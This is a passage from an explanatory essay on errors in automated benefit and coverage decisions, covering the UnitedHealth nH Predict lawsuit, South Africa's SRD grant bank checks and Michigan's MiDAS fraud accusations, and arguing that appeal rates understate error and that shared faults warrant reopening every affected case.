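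The lawsuit *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* relies on this kind of figure. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used a tool called nH Predict to cut off care for older patients after they left hospital, and that the tool has an error rate of over 90%. They base that rate on the share of denials reversed on appeal. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both allegations are right, appeals have reversed about 0.18% of the denials and provide almost no evidence about the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let some of the contract claims proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

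A low success rate on appeal can also mislead. The organisations suing over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant say that the state's databases wrongly exclude 33% of people and that the state rejects 99% of appeals. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges historic*, reports these figures as the organisations' arguments, and no court has adopted them. Both figures could be true, however, because the people appealing could not submit new evidence, and a review that checks the same data again will usually reach the same answer.

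A random sample of all refusals gives a much better estimate of the error rate. If an agency rechecked 400 refusals and found 60 wrong, it could put the rate at 15%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points.

Appeals are more useful for locating a fault than for measuring how common faults are. Pike's appeal could lead the agency to the hotel's report, but only if someone looks beyond her case. Suppose each of the forty people has a 5% chance of appealing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one appeals is 87%, but the chance of two or more appeals, which would suggest a pattern, is only 60%. If each person has a 1% chance of appealing, those figures fall to 33% and 6%. The agency should therefore trace the source of the error after every successful appeal instead of waiting for a second one.

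### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without enough to live on. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. The government checks each application automatically against its own databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, and against the applicant's bank account. If deposits exceed R624 in a month, the applicant does not get the grant.

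The bank check counts money regardless of what it is for. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit might be a short-term loan or cash that someone is holding for a relative. The databases are often out of date, so someone who has lost a job may still appear to have one.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules rather than individual refusals. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa largely agreed, ruling that the database and bank checks, the requirement to apply online and the ban on new evidence in appeals were unconstitutional. The court held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so an occasional gift does not count.

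The government's best argument was that a grant for millions of people needs automated safeguards against fraud. It also said that no other method could check income as reliably as bank records. Twala accepted that safeguards were necessary, but found that the government was using these to limit the number of recipients and save money.

The National Treasury also argued that people could correct mistakes on appeal, but the government conceded in court that appellants could not submit further evidence. Someone whose deposit was a loan could not prove it, so individual appeals, however many, could not have achieved what this case was meant to achieve.

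The government appealed, which in South Africa normally suspends a court's order until the higher court rules. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons (2026), in *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November (Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The social development department is waiting for the ruling before it finalises the policy meant to replace the grant.

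Even if the organisations win, people the state wrongly refused may get nothing for the months they missed. The High Court ordered the government to plan for a higher grant and a higher income limit, and to fix delays in paying people it had already approved, but it did not order the government to reconsider past refusals.

A court might hesitate to do so partly because of the possible cost. The organisations cited a 2021 study by SALDRU, a research unit, which suggested that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. If that were still the number, arrears at R370 a month would come to about R20 billion a year. The grant's whole budget for 2024–25 was R33.6 billion.

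### Michigan's false fraud accusations

Michigan eventually rechecked its past decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used software called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often without any human review. The software looked for conflicts between records, but it could create one by spreading a worker's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who worked for the first month and claimed benefits for the next two would then appear to have earned wages while claiming them.

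The agency sent these people a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not reply within ten days, the software could classify their cases as fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. People had thirty days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state began taking the money.

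After a federal lawsuit and public criticism, the agency rechecked 62,784 fraud decisions:

| How the agency made the accusation | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 of the automated cases. Cases with human involvement were wrong less often, though staff may have handled different kinds of case. Even so, a 44% error rate in fraud accusations is appalling. Unlike appeal results, these percentages measure errors across all the decisions, because the agency did not wait for people to complain.

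The agency refunded about $21 million, but the refunds did not compensate people who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Grant Bauserman and others had sued in 2015 on behalf of everyone in this position. The state first argued that they had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this in 2019, holding that the time limit ran from when the state took someone's property, not from when it issued the notice. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages for a breach of their right to due process under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October.

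### When one ruling should reopen every case

When many cases share a fault, the agency has good reason to reopen all of them, but it may still need facts about each case to decide it correctly.

Correcting the decisions in Pike's case takes very little. Staff can remove the hotel's report, rerun the forty claims and pay everyone who now qualifies. If thirty-six claimants qualify and four fail for another reason, those four should get a new letter giving that reason and a new chance to appeal. None of the forty should have to request a review first. Medicaid agencies did much the same when they reinstated people after the household error.

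Michigan could not tell from the data alone who had committed fraud, but it could have helped people before finding out. The software's accusations were so unreliable, and the notices so poor, that it would have been reasonable to cancel all 40,195 at once, return the money and reopen only those with real evidence. Checking each case first meant that about 34,000 innocent people had to wait so that the state could keep its claims against some 6,000 others. Blanket cancellation is harder to justify for the cases with human involvement, since more than half of those accusations were upheld. For those cases, the agency could have stopped collecting money while it reviewed each one.

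South Africa's refusals need more case-by-case review, because the bank record does not show whether a deposit was a wage or a loan. The government could still reopen the cases together by inviting everyone the bank check excluded to explain their deposits. It would then have to assess each explanation separately.

Governments object that reopening old decisions is expensive and makes budgets unpredictable. British law largely reflects this concern. When a court or tribunal finds in one claimant's case that the benefits department misread the law, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally prevents others from using the ruling to claim arrears for the time before it. This protects the budget, but it also lets the department save money by delaying a ruling against it, and it favours people who knew enough to appeal early over those who trusted the department's letter. A limit on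 how far back arrears can go would control the cost more fairly, because it would treat everyone affected by the same error alike.

Reopening cases can also hurt people. The slipped column that wrongly showed Pike as employed may also have hidden another person's job, in which case correcting the report would show that the agency should not be paying that person. The agency can correct the refusals in bulk, but it should let each person who stands to lose money respond to the new evidence before it stops their payments.
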